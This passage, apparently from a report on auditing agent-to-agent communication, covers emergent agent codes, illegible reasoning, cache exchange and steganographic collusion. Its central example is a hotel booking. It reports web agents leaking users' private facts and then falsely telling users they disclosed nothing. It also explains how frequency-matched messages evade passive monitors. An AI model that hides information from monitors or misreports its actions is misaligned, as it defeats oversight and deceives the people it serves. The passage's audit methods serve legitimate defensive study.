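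Another result in the paper matters more for auditing. Some of the bots that kept to English feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later give it up as a concession. An auditor could have read every word but would have needed to know the bot's private values to see that it was bluffing.

### Translating by what a listener would believe

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) describes a way to translate a code used by two agents if an auditor has records of what the sender saw each time it sent a message. There are no bilingual texts to learn from, so the method treats a message and a human phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation.

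1. Estimate how often the agent sends each message in each situation. Bayes' rule then gives β, the probabilities a listener should assign to the possible situations after receiving the message.
2. Do the same for phrases that people used in the same game, which gives β′ for each phrase.
3. Translate the message as the phrase with the smallest divergence, Σ β log(β/β′), summed over the situations and averaged over whatever else the listener might know. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical.

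Take the four kinds of guest again, with two signals and four phrases. The figures are invented.

| | Impatient, large budget | Impatient, small budget | Patient, large budget | Patient, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal BA | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Signal CC | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| "She's in a hurry" | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| "Money is no object" | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| "She'd pay anything to get this settled" | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
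| "It's a guest" | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

For BA, the divergence from "She'd pay anything to get this settled" is

0.7 log₂(0.7/0.8) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.1) + 2 × 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 bits.

"She's in a hurry" and "Money is no object" each come to 0.43 bits, and "It's a guest" comes to 0.64, so the method picks the right phrase.

CC mostly means a guest who is either hurried and short of money or relaxed and well off. Agents might find this category useful if the same middling price suits both groups, but none of the phrases divides guests that way. The divergence from CC is 1.27 bits for "She's in a hurry" and for "Money is no object", and 2.20 for "She'd pay anything to get this settled". The closest match is "It's a guest", at 0.53 bits. From that translation, the auditor would conclude that CC carries no information about the guest, although CC rules out half the possibilities with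 90% confidence.

An auditor should therefore check the divergence as well as the translation. A large divergence suggests that no phrase on the list fits. Adding "hurried and poor, or relaxed and rich" to the list would fix this example, but the auditor would have to think of that description first. The phrases come from people, who may never have needed to say it.

Andreas and colleagues considered matching messages by what listeners do instead of what they believe, but decided against it because a translation can produce the right action and still give a false picture of the world. If a hotel's agent raises the price equally for ill guests and for guests who give in, matching by price would treat "She's ill" and "She gives in if you wait" as translations of each other. They also proved that matching beliefs limits how much translation can harm behaviour. If no translation diverges by more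 than D, measured with natural logarithms, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. This limit is loose, since a divergence of only 0.07 bits allows a loss of about 0.3.

In tests on naming colours and describing birds, the method did better than choosing the phrase that people most often used in the same situation. A harder test was a driving game in which two simulated cars that couldn't see each other exchanged lists of 64 numbers to avoid colliding. The human phrases came from about 400 games between people. After reading a translated message, a computer model of a human listener had to choose which of two situations the sending car was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages that people had written. That accuracy is much too low to support a conclusion about any single message.

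The method could still be useful for hotel bookings, because human travel agents have long described clients to hotels, and recordings of their calls could supply the phrases. The auditor would also need the files each assistant had read before each message, including Dana's.

### Language models play the same games

The networks in these older experiments started with no language. Agents built on large language models already have English, and they can adapt to a game by reading a record of earlier rounds, without any change to the network. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two agents based on gpt-5.4-mini play for 200 rounds. Each of the eight objects was red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. The receiver chose among four objects each round, so a guess had a 25% chance of being right. After each round, both agents learned the right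 answer.

The researchers varied the agents' memory and the number of different messages they could send, called capacity. With five symbols and two-symbol messages, capacity was 25. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds, and some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. Averaged over three runs at capacity 25, agents with notebooks were right in 86.7% of the last 50 rounds, and agents without them in 74.7%. At capacity 8, both kinds scored 54.2%. There was then exactly one message per object, so if two objects got the same message early on, another message was left unused. To fix this, both agents had to find the unused message and settle on the same new meaning for it, which they rarely did.

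Knowing English didn't lead most pairs of agents to invent compositional codes. They settled on a list with one entry per object, and the successful notebook runs at capacity 25 had an average topographic similarity of only 0.10. But the notebooks were in English. One sender wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" and a rule for combining them, so an auditor who obtained that page could have read the sender's messages immediately.

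An auditor would need the version of the notebook that was in use when the messages were sent, though. Some senders changed which object a message referred to during the game, which confused the receivers and would equally confuse an auditor with an old copy. Since agents overwrite their notebooks, a company that keeps only the latest version may be unable to decode last month's messages.

Other language-model agents developed codes that were written in plain text in their instructions. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, paired two models from different providers and had a separate program rewrite each model's instructions based on its scores. The sender used 12 binary symbols to describe one of 4,096 four-letter strings, and the receiver had to pick that string out of eight. Successful pairs gave each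 letter its own block of three symbols, and could still communicate after the researchers removed their memory of earlier rounds. In a game where the message was too short for separate blocks, the basic method barely beat chance, and an improved one worked only in some runs.

Models from different makers are bad at inventing a shared code when they have no earlier rounds to learn from. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) with a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light, and the other sees only the light and guesses the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first agent can instead give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net gain of 5. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, each model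 presented its choice as the usual or natural one.

Gemini 3 Pro's habit was consistent enough to let it coordinate with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 did worse when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then nearly always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Newer models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option of revealing the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

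Kouwenhoven and colleagues taught made-up words for coloured shapes, such as "watopo", to pairs of people, pairs of agents running Llama 3 70B, and mixed pairs of one person and one agent. The pairs then used the words in a game and could change them. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate. Pairs of agents more often let one word cover several meanings, while the words of mixed pairs were closer to those of human pairs. Having people take part may therefore keep a code more human-like, although an outsider would still have to learn what its words mean.

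### What carries over to assistants

The lessons that transfer best from the older experiments are warnings about evidence, and they apply to any kind of agent, from small networks to language models. Rewarding agents for success doesn't by itself favour a code that humans can read. A correlation between a symbol and a kind of guest doesn't show that any agent uses the symbol, or that it means what the auditor thinks.

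The experiments with small networks are a poor guide to how often assistants will invent codes. Those networks had no existing language, and many of the games allowed only meaningless symbols. Dana's assistant can write "She gives in if you wait", so it doesn't need a code unless something penalises plain words. Cost might penalise them, since companies typically pay for models by the amount of text. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models develop efficient conventions over repeated games if the set-up rewards both success and short messages.

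Agents in real bookings also get worse feedback than Talebirad and colleagues' agents, which learned the right answer after every round. A hotel's agent never learns for certain that Dana was impatient, only that she accepted the price, which she might have done for many other reasons. A code about people's characters would therefore probably take far more rounds to develop than a code about red circles, and an assistant that deals with a hotel only once has no chance to develop one.

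An auditor should look first where those conditions are likely to hold. A popular assistant and a large hotel chain's agent might deal with each other thousands of times a day, and both might keep notes. Two agents running on the same model might share a habit without any practice, like Gemini 3 Pro's habit with the light. If the agents adapt only through notes and instructions, as in the 2026 experiments, the auditor should ask for every dated version of those files.

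If a company trains the models, the code may exist only in the networks' weights, and the notes may contain no key. The riskiest arrangement is one in which two agents learn together and are rewarded only for the deal, which is what made Facebook's bots drift. Lewis and colleagues prevented the drift by keeping one bot fixed and regularly returning to training on human dialogues, so an auditor could ask whether the company did anything similar.

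## When language-model agents stop writing plain language

Agents built on large language models start out with English, but their messages to each other can still become hard for people to follow. News reports in the autumn of 2026 tended to call any such case a new language. An auditor has to be more specific, because messages can be unreadable for different reasons, each calling for different evidence. Suppose Dana's assistant wants the hotel's agent to know that she gives in if it waits:

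| What the assistant sends | Why it is hard to read | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold px, folds late" | Compression. The assistant has dropped or shortened words. | Some knowledge of the trade, and a few longer versions of the same message |
| "She's another Rotterdam" | Jargon tied to shared context. Both agents remember a guest in Rotterdam who paid up after two days. | The earlier exchange about that guest |
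| "K7" | A deliberately proposed code. The agents agreed last month what K7 means. | The message in which they agreed it |
| 4,096 numbers | Vectors in place of text. There are no words to interpret. | The model that produced them and the text it had read |

The shorthand, the reference to Rotterdam and the code K7 each have a key in ordinary text, if anyone kept it, but the list of numbers does not.

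### The vocabulary of Emergence World

Emergence, a New York company, runs simulated worlds in which AI agents live together for weeks. Its second run put ten agents in each of eight worlds for 16 days, according to Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026). Seven worlds each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth ran on a mix of models. The agents had more than 120 tools, real news and New York's weather. They also had an economy with a central bank and a reputation system, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary on Robert Booth's *Guardian* report of 15 September.

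One agent began warning others that "the ledger remembers", meaning that their actions were on record and would affect their standing later. Other agents took up the phrase and used it about 5,000 times in all. If the ten agents of a single world did this, each used it about 31 times a day. Other expressions had narrower meanings:

- "Clean null", in the GPT world, meant a verified absence of any signal, which the agents treated as evidence in itself (863 uses).
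- "Name-first", in the Claude world, meant taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it (1,065 uses).
- "Cold read", in the mixed world, meant a check by someone with no stake in the result (1,472 uses).

The company's researchers couldn't understand a large share of the messages. Within days, that share approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, and passed 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world but stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds for almost the whole run.

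In *Emergence World*, Emergence's paper on its platform and the platform's first run, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain that the platform logs every action, line of dialogue and memory entry with its full context. Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that observability isn't the same as understandability. Of the conditions for an audit, the company had access to the messages and a complete record of them, but not a correct reading.

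The best-known phrase, "the ledger remembers", is poor evidence of this problem. SmarterArticles attributes it to an agent running on a Mistral model. Unless that agent was in the mixed world, the phrase comes from a world where researchers could follow more than 95% of the messages.

The expressions that someone has explained also concern the agents' own conduct, such as who checked what and who can be trusted, and none describes a human principal. As SmarterArticles points out, agents with trust scores and standing to lose have more reason to develop words for trust. Agents that sell rooms might develop words for guests instead, but Emergence's run doesn't test that.

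### How a phrase gets around

According to Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Baronchelli has spent twenty years studying how groups settle on shared words, and thinks some vocabulary of this kind was to be expected.

The standard model is the Naming Game. Two agents meet, and one of them, the speaker, uses a name it knows for some object. If the hearer also knows that name, both drop every other name they had for the object. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Suppose an agent that knows both "cold read" and "fresh eyes" meets one that knows only "cold read". If the first agent says "cold read", it will forget "fresh eyes", and one fewer agent will be able to pass that name on. Over many meetings, the whole population can settle on one name, although no agent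 ever sees what the population as a whole is doing.

Centola and Baronchelli ran a version with people in 2015. Pairs named the same face and earned a reward if their names matched. When everyone could meet everyone, a single name took over. When people met only certain others, different names could survive in different parts of the group. An auditor's glossary compiled from one hotel chain's agents might therefore not work for another's. A later experiment with language models found that a group could develop a preference its members didn't have individually, so testing one agent alone wouldn't reveal which words a group will use.

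Agents in Emergence World could retain a phrase in several ways. Akkil and colleagues describe an automatic record of events and dialogue, diaries that agents write and reread, and a file on each acquaintance with labels such as the level of trust. An agent that heard "the ledger remembers" could find the phrase in its own notes a week later and take it for an established expression.

But a phrase can become common without spreading from agent to agent. Ten copies of one model might each find the same wording natural, much as two copies of Gemini 3 Pro gave a light the same meaning without any practice. Researchers could check this in the logs. If agents used a phrase only after hearing or reading it, they probably learned it from each other. If several used it before hearing or reading it, the model's own habits are the better explanation. Emergence ran each world only once, so running the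 same world again would also help, because a phrase that reappears in a new run can't have come from the first run's conversations.

### Slang that a patient reader can learn

Baronchelli says nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid anything. In his reading, some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything. The headline of Fernández de Lis's article implies that the agents meant to exclude people. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) more cautiously calls the same vocabulary jargon.

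SmarterArticles argues that the agents' language is ordinary slang, and explains some of the strangest sentences to show it. A Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" was the agents' term for independent reviewers, so the document had been through three reviews and improved with each. A DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". That sentence remains odd, but a reader can look up its words. Demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset, and to ghost someone is to stop replying to them.

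This argument is convincing about the "cold hands", because the explanation uses a term whose meaning is clear from other messages. It is weaker for the sentence about demurrage, because a reader who knows what each word means still can't tell what the valve is or what the agent wanted done about it. Fernández de Lis lists that sentence and "mouthless action-change" among those the researchers themselves couldn't decipher.

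A plausible explanation can still be wrong, and outsiders can't yet check any of these interpretations against the full record because Emergence has announced the transcripts of the second run but not released them. With the transcripts, researchers could test how easily people can learn the slang. They could compile a glossary from the first eight days, give it to people who hadn't seen any of the messages, and ask them to predict from messages in the second half what the receiving agent would do next. If they did as well as they do with plain English, the sceptics would be right in practice as well as in principle.

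Even then, learning what the agents' phrases mean takes time. A person investigating a finished booking can spend an afternoon on one phrase, but a monitor has to block or allow a message before anyone has worked out what it means.

### What unreadable messages do to an audit's numbers

An auditor who reads 3,000 random messages and finds nothing improper can put the violation rate below about 0.1%. That assumes the auditor understood all of them. Suppose the auditor couldn't follow 40%, as in the Claude world:

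- messages read and found proper: 1,800
- messages not understood: 1,200
- upper bound for the readable messages: 3/1,800 ≈ 0.17%.

The auditor can apply the 0.17% bound to all the messages only by assuming that unreadable messages are no more likely to be improper than readable ones. Without that assumption, all the unreadable messages could be improper, and the bound for the whole set is over 40%. Even if only 5% of the messages are unreadable, the bound without the assumption is over 5%, about fifty times the 0.1% that a fully readable sample would have given.

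The remedy is to work hard on some of the unreadable messages. The auditor could pick 300 of the 1,200 at random and trace every odd phrase back to its origin. If all 300 turn out to be proper, the bound for the unreadable messages drops to about 1%, and the bound for the whole set is roughly

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.17% ≈ 0.5%,

with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two bounds has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. The 300 have to be a random selection. Explaining the 300 easiest messages would show very little about the rest.

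### Codes that agents settle on purpose

In Emergence World, expressions caught on without anyone proposing a code. GlossoGen, an open-source platform for experiments on agents' language, includes a stage where agents can agree on a code. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes GlossoGen's main scenario, in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. A stranger at the scene can see the symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine, so a doctor who does has to rely on the stranger's description. The alien deteriorates if the two take too long to communicate.

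Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found in *GlossoGen* that language-model agents moved so far from English that people couldn't understand them. This happened only when the agents were under pressure to be efficient, ran on a strong enough model, and had a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions.

The resulting languages were compositional and also morphologically productive, meaning that agents could form new words from parts by rule. In an invented example, "mip" means guest, "tor" means hotel and the ending "-ka" means "gives in if you wait", so "mipka" describes Dana. An auditor who knows these parts can understand "torka" on first sight, but even a compositional code is unreadable to an auditor who doesn't know its parts.

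Newcomers could learn these languages just from seeing them in use. Weaker models could learn an existing language even though only stronger ones could create one. So an agent that never invents a code when a company tests it alone might still learn one from a more capable agent and use it.

The same finding could help auditors, since a weaker model that they control might learn the code from the logs and act as an interpreter. But newcomers in the experiments took an active part in learning, whereas an interpreter that has only old logs can't try out a word to see how the other agents react. Researchers have also tried machine translation of invented codes without any paired examples, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports that the translations sometimes contain made-up details. An auditor could test an interpreter on messages where the sender's situation is on record before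 relying on it for others.

Dana's assistant and a hotel's agent already face some pressure to be brief, because text costs money, and they may well run on strong models. They would usually lack the postmortem, but a booking platform might supply one by having agents from both sides review the day's failed bookings together. The record of those reviews would be the first thing for an auditor to request, because the key is most likely to be there.

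Schmidt Sciences also raises the problem that a person can't take over from an agent whose past exchanges they can't read, even when there has been no misconduct. If the hotel's agent fails, the night clerk inherits the note "mipka" and can't tell whether it refers to Dana's price or her heart.

### Training that makes text illegible

The agents in Emergence World developed their vocabulary while running on existing models and carried it from one day to the next in memory files. The platform's design includes no retraining, so erasing the memories should remove most of the slang, and the logs should contain the first use of every expression. Unreadable habits that a model picks up during training are stored in its weights. They will appear even in conversations with no earlier history, and the logs of those conversations will not contain a key for decoding them.

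The main concern is a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, which many models write before they answer. Dana's assistant might write there that the hotel will settle faster if it knows she gives in. If the reasoning is readable, an auditor could learn from it why the assistant sent a particular message.

Training can make it unreadable without anyone intending this. In *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, Eadicicco (2026) reports the view of Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, that a model trained to take fewer steps or use less power may do best with reasoning that doesn't look like legible English. A simple reward shows how. Say a model earns 1 point for a correct booking and loses 0.01 for each token, a word or piece of a word, that it writes:

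- 12 tokens of plain English: 1 − 0.12 = 0.88
- 3 tokens of shorthand: 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

If the English and the shorthand lead to the same booking, training will favour the shorthand. A further penalty of 0.10 for text that people can't read would reduce the shorthand's score to 0.87, slightly below the score for English. A slightly larger penalty per token would put the shorthand ahead again. The developer also needs some way to score readability, and text can read well without describing what the model is doing.

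Models can drift into unreadable text even without a penalty for length. Facebook's negotiating bots and some early runs of Anthropic's autoencoder did so because their rewards depended only on the result.

Chris Painter helps lead METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He told Eadicicco that if models adopt their own language for reasoning, there may "just be numbers everywhere" when investigators look. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, expects something more like the shorthand people use in their own notes, which looks like gibberish to anyone else.

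In its September 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than older models, could do more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote. OpenAI said that if the trend continued, it would lose confidence in its present ability to detect undesirable behaviour, and that it was investigating why the model had gained this control.

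None of those findings is about invented words. Astra's reasoning could be in good English and still omit the step that matters. Such an omission is worse for an auditor than jargon, because an auditor who reads "mouthless action-change" at least knows they haven't understood something. If the assistant worked out that Dana gives in but didn't write that down, its reasoning text might contain only "Contact hotel, request two beds", and the auditor would have no reason to look further. Companies can train models to write out their reasoning, but according to Riedl this makes the models slower and more expensive to run.

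### Handing over numbers

In latent communication, agents send each other numbers computed by their models instead of text. One form uses hidden states, the activations that each layer of a model passes to the next. Normally, a model uses its last hidden state to choose one token, and the receiving model converts that token back into a list of numbers. Sending the hidden state directly avoids both conversions.

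The other form uses the key-value cache, which works as the model's record of what it has read. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key k and a value v. When it processes a later token, it computes a query q and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to e^(q·kᵢ/√d)

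and d is the number of entries in a key. The model stores the keys and values so that it needn't compute them again for each new token. If another agent receives this cache, it can continue as if it had read the text itself. That works directly when both agents run the same model. If they run different models, somebody has to train an additional component that converts one model's numbers into the other's.

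Vectors have far more room than words:

- one token from a vocabulary of 100,000: log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits
- one vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits.

The vector has nearly 4,000 times the capacity of the token. But capacity measures how many different messages a channel could carry, and the information actually put into it can be far less. In a model with 32 layers whose keys and values have 1,024 entries each, the cache holds 32 × 2 × 1,024 numbers, or about a million bits, for every token. If Dana's medical file is 2,000 tokens long, it takes up about 4 kilobytes as tokens and about 260 megabytes as a cache. The model computed the cache from the file by a fixed procedure, so anybody with the file and the model could produce the same cache. The 260 megabytes therefore can't contain more about Dana than the 4 kilobytes did.

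A smaller channel wouldn't protect her either, because whether she has a heart condition is at most one bit of information and a single token can carry many bits.

A cache may carry things the assistant would have left out of a message. The message "A room with two beds, Friday to Sunday, please" doesn't mention her diagnosis, but the cache the assistant built while reading her file contains it. Deleting the file's part of the cache might not be enough. The model computed the keys and values for "two beds" with her file in its context, and above the first layer they depend on everything that came before, so they may retain traces of the file. To be safe, the assistant's maker would have to compute a new cache from the message alone, so the assistant could simply send the message instead.

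### Swapping caches and recomputing them

An auditor can test whether the content of a cache matters by swapping caches between tasks:

1. Create bookings for a large number of invented guests, and record the cache that the assistant passes on for each.
2. Let the hotel's agent handle every booking with the right cache.
3. Repeat each booking with a cache from some other guest's booking, and change nothing else.
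4. Compare the rooms and prices.

If the results are the same, the hotel's agent isn't using what the caches contain about individual guests. It could still do much better with a cache than without one, because any cache from a hotel booking might help it recognise the kind of task. Comparing a cache with no cache would then overstate how much the agents communicate, which is another reason to follow Lowe and colleagues' advice against using blanks.

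If the results do change, something specific to the guest got through, but the swap doesn't show whether it was, say, the number of beds, the dates or the diagnosis. To test for the diagnosis, the auditor can prepare two versions of a guest's file that differ only in the heart condition, compute a cache from each, and see whether the hotel's agent quotes a different price. Like a probe, this method tests only for information the auditor already suspects was passed on.

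As with an invented symbol, a test based on prices can't detect information that the hotel's agent received but didn't act on. The hotel could still extract the diagnosis from the cache later with a probe or a tool that translates activations into text.

An integrity check can show whether anyone altered a cache on the way, but not what the cache contains. If the assistant and the hotel compute the same digest for the cache, nobody altered it. This helps security because a person looking at 260 megabytes of numbers wouldn't notice a change that alters what the receiving agent does. But the digests would match whether the cache was harmless or contained Dana's whole medical history.

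An auditor could learn more by recomputing the cache from the exact text the assistant had read, using the same version of its model. The auditor can then compare the result with the cache the hotel received, allowing for small rounding differences. If they match, the cache contains nothing that wasn't in the text, and the auditor can read the text instead. The text sets an upper limit on what the hotel's agent could have learned from the cache, but doesn't show what the agent actually took in. If they don't match, somebody altered the cache or the records are incomplete. The method becomes laborious when several agents receive a cache, add to it and pass it on, because the auditor then needs the inputs and model of every agent in the chain.

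### Where agents exchange vectors now

Dana's assistant is currently unlikely to send vectors to a hotel's agent. An agent built on a rented model normally has no access to the model's activations, and A2A doesn't give agents access to each other's inner workings. The agents in Emergence World and GlossoGen also exchanged text rather than vectors, though the text became strange.

Latent exchange is more feasible inside one company that runs several agents on its own copy of a model. It could save each agent from rereading the same documents, and outsiders could not detect it from the finished booking. Providers already reuse caches for this reason when many requests begin with the same text, but the text still exists and an auditor can ask for it. Auditing is harder when a company lets one agent pass its cache to another and keeps only the final answer. An auditor should ask such a company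 for the text each agent read and the exact model version, because both the recomputation and a fair swap require them.

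## Information carried by messages that look ordinary

A polite request for a room in plain English contains no slang or code for an auditor to decipher, but its wording can still depend on something private that the assistant knows about Dana.

### Prisoners and confined programs

Steganography means hiding information in a message so that an observer cannot tell it is there. Gustavus Simmons gave the standard illustration in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells may write to each other only if the warden reads every letter. They want to plan an escape, so their letters must convey the plan while looking innocent to him. The warden is called passive if he only reads the letters and active if he also alters them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and received the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

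Lampson asked a similar question about software in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), ten years before Simmons. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer cuts off its files and messages, the program could vary the amount on its bill, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it uses the computer, which another program could notice as changes in speed. Lampson kept the term "covert channel" for routes like the changes in speed, which nobody meant to carry information. For agents, it is more useful to define a covert channel broadly, as any route that carries information its designers didn't intend it to carry. Under this definition, the hotel searches Dana's assistant makes are a covert channel if they reveal her diagnosis.

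Lampson also explained why leaks are harder to catch than bad work. A program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results to complain about, but one that leaks generally leaves no sign. Dana would notice a room on the fourth floor, but not a choice of words that leaked information.

### Two phrasings, used equally often

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured how well a message is hidden by comparing two sets of probabilities. P_C gives the probability of each ordinary message, and P_S gives the probability of each message when the sender is hiding something. The hiding is secure up to ε if the divergence between them is at most ε:

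D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(m) log(P_C(m)/P_S(m)) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. If ε is zero, both kinds of sender produce every message equally often, and nobody who sees only the messages can tell them apart.

Suppose the assistant asks for a price in one of two ways, "What would that cost?" or "How much would that be?", and normally uses each half the time. Suppose also that half of all guests give in if the hotel waits. A signalling assistant asks "What would that cost?" for the guests who give in and uses the other question for the rest. This is how often each assistant asks "What would that cost?":

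| | Guests who give in | Guests who hold out | All guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Signalling assistant | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last column is the same for both assistants, so the divergence is zero. But a hotel agent that knows the habit learns one bit about each guest. Reading a million messages wouldn't help a monitor, because the assistants differ only in which guest gets which question, and the monitor doesn't know which guests give in.

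The example works only if the fact is as evenly split as the phrasings. Only one guest in twenty has a heart condition, so an assistant that used the two questions to signal this would ask one of them 95% of the time, which a monitor would notice. If each question must appear half the time, the choice between them can convey at most about 0.05 of the 0.29 bits of information about the condition. Real messages can be worded in far more than two ways, so this limit shouldn't reassure an auditor much.

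Researchers have worried for some years about AI agents exchanging information covertly, and *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) made this a research topic of its own. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) showed experimentally that current language models can do this, and that what a message reveals depends partly on the reader's history with the sender. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a cryptographic result that, in theory, allows hidden conversations no efficient observer can tell from ordinary ones.

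### What matching frequencies certify

Pandey and colleagues asked what a passive monitor can conclude when an assistant sends each message exactly as often as an honest one would. Their hypothetical monitor knows these frequencies, how common each private fact is, and even which kinds of leak to suspect, but not which private record lay behind any particular message.

They proved that the leak could then be anywhere from zero to a maximum set by the two sets of frequencies. For a fact that is true half the time, and two messages that the assistant sends two thirds and one third of the time, the range is 0 to 0.459 bits. The monitor can't narrow this range by watching longer or by watching what the hotel's agent does, since that agent responds only to the messages.

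When message frequencies match, the hotel's agent will receive the usual mix of messages and so take the usual mix of actions. If the frequencies also match within each type of booking, the assistant gets as many bookings right as an honest one would. But a match rules out extra leakage only if, for each type of booking, the assistant has just one permitted message or all the guests share the same private facts.

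To stay hidden, the signalling assistant must also match an ordinary assistant's phrasing frequencies across whole conversations. If it asks about two guests' prices in a row, its choices of phrasing look independent. But if it asks twice about the same guest, it uses the same phrasing both times, whereas an ordinary assistant would repeat itself half the time. A monitor that compares pairs of messages could notice this, but not one that scores each message separately.

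In the experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read invented incident reports and sent each to one of 16 destinations. The reports also contained administrative details that the model was told not to mention, and the researchers chose one yes-or-no fact from these details as the secret. They compared the ordinary model with two modified senders. An "approximate" sender slightly changed how often each message appeared, and a "matching" sender kept these frequencies almost unchanged. A simple program could read the secret from the approximate sender's messages in all 8,192 test rounds and from the matching sender's in 97.7%. Both senders sent about 99% of reports to the right place, as the ordinary model did.

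The researchers then tried several monitors. Each score below is the chance that a monitor rates a modified sender's output as more suspicious than the ordinary model's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | Approximate sender | Matching sender |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for odd text, one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Knows the approximate sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows that method, 16 messages together | 0.972 | 0.540 |
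| Knows the code and the secret, 16 messages together | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With its threshold set in advance, the monitor that scored 0.972 caught only 36 of 64 sets of messages and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest sets. The monitor that knew the secrets did better because it could check the messages against them. This check also made the matching sender easy to catch.

The experiment used one small model and 64 invented reports, and the researchers built the leaks themselves, so it doesn't show how often assistants leak information this way. An assistant that matched the ordinary model, the experiment's baseline, could still be indiscreet, because that model openly stated at least one forbidden detail in 18.8% of its messages.

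### Choices that reveal a fact without any intent to

An agent can also reveal a private fact by using it to make a choice. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026) tested web-browsing agents running on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent first learned something private about its user on one website. It then did a task on another, where it could pick an option that matched the fact or a general option that worked equally well. The user had told it, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

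In one scenario, the agent read that its user belonged to a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. It could register through the union or choose "Continue without an organization". Agents that had read about the user's affiliation picked the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions, and the event's website recorded the choice. Across all 20 scenarios, agents revealed the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions.

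In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before reaching the second website, that it wouldn't share what it had learned. It still revealed the fact in 784 of them (57%), only slightly less often than in the remaining sessions, where it revealed the fact in 62%. Nothing in this setting rewarded a leak, and nobody had tampered with the websites. One Claude agent opened the guide for its user's subscription plan and apparently didn't count the click as telling anyone, explaining that it "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to ...".

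Agents sometimes recognised the problem. They rarely revealed which health provider held a user's records, and in 88% of those sessions they entered the details by hand instead. They were much worse at concealing facts such as the user's occupation or subscription. Opening the guide for the user's own plan reveals that plan to the website, which this user had asked the agent to avoid. The agent may be excused, because many people would want their assistant to open that guide.

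An auditor who relied on the agents' own accounts would often get the wrong answer. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final report assured the user that it had disclosed no personal details. Dana's assistant could likewise promise discretion, then skip every hotel with stairs without meaning to reveal anything, and still give a booking site good reason to guess that she is ill.

### Planting known facts

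The passive monitor fails because it can't match messages to private facts. An auditor who invents the guests knows those facts and can make the match. As in the test for caches, the auditor writes pairs of files that differ in only one fact, then compares the assistant's messages for each group. Ideally, outsiders see the same thing whatever the private fact is, which security researchers call noninterference. A language model's wording varies from run to run, so the auditor has to compare how often each wording appears.

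With the two questions about price, the auditor would find that one question goes to every guest who gives in and to nobody else. Ten guests in each group would be plenty to establish that. Fainter signals need more. Suppose the assistant uses a phrase in 50% of messages for healthy guests and 60% for ill ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs

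n ≈ 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 390

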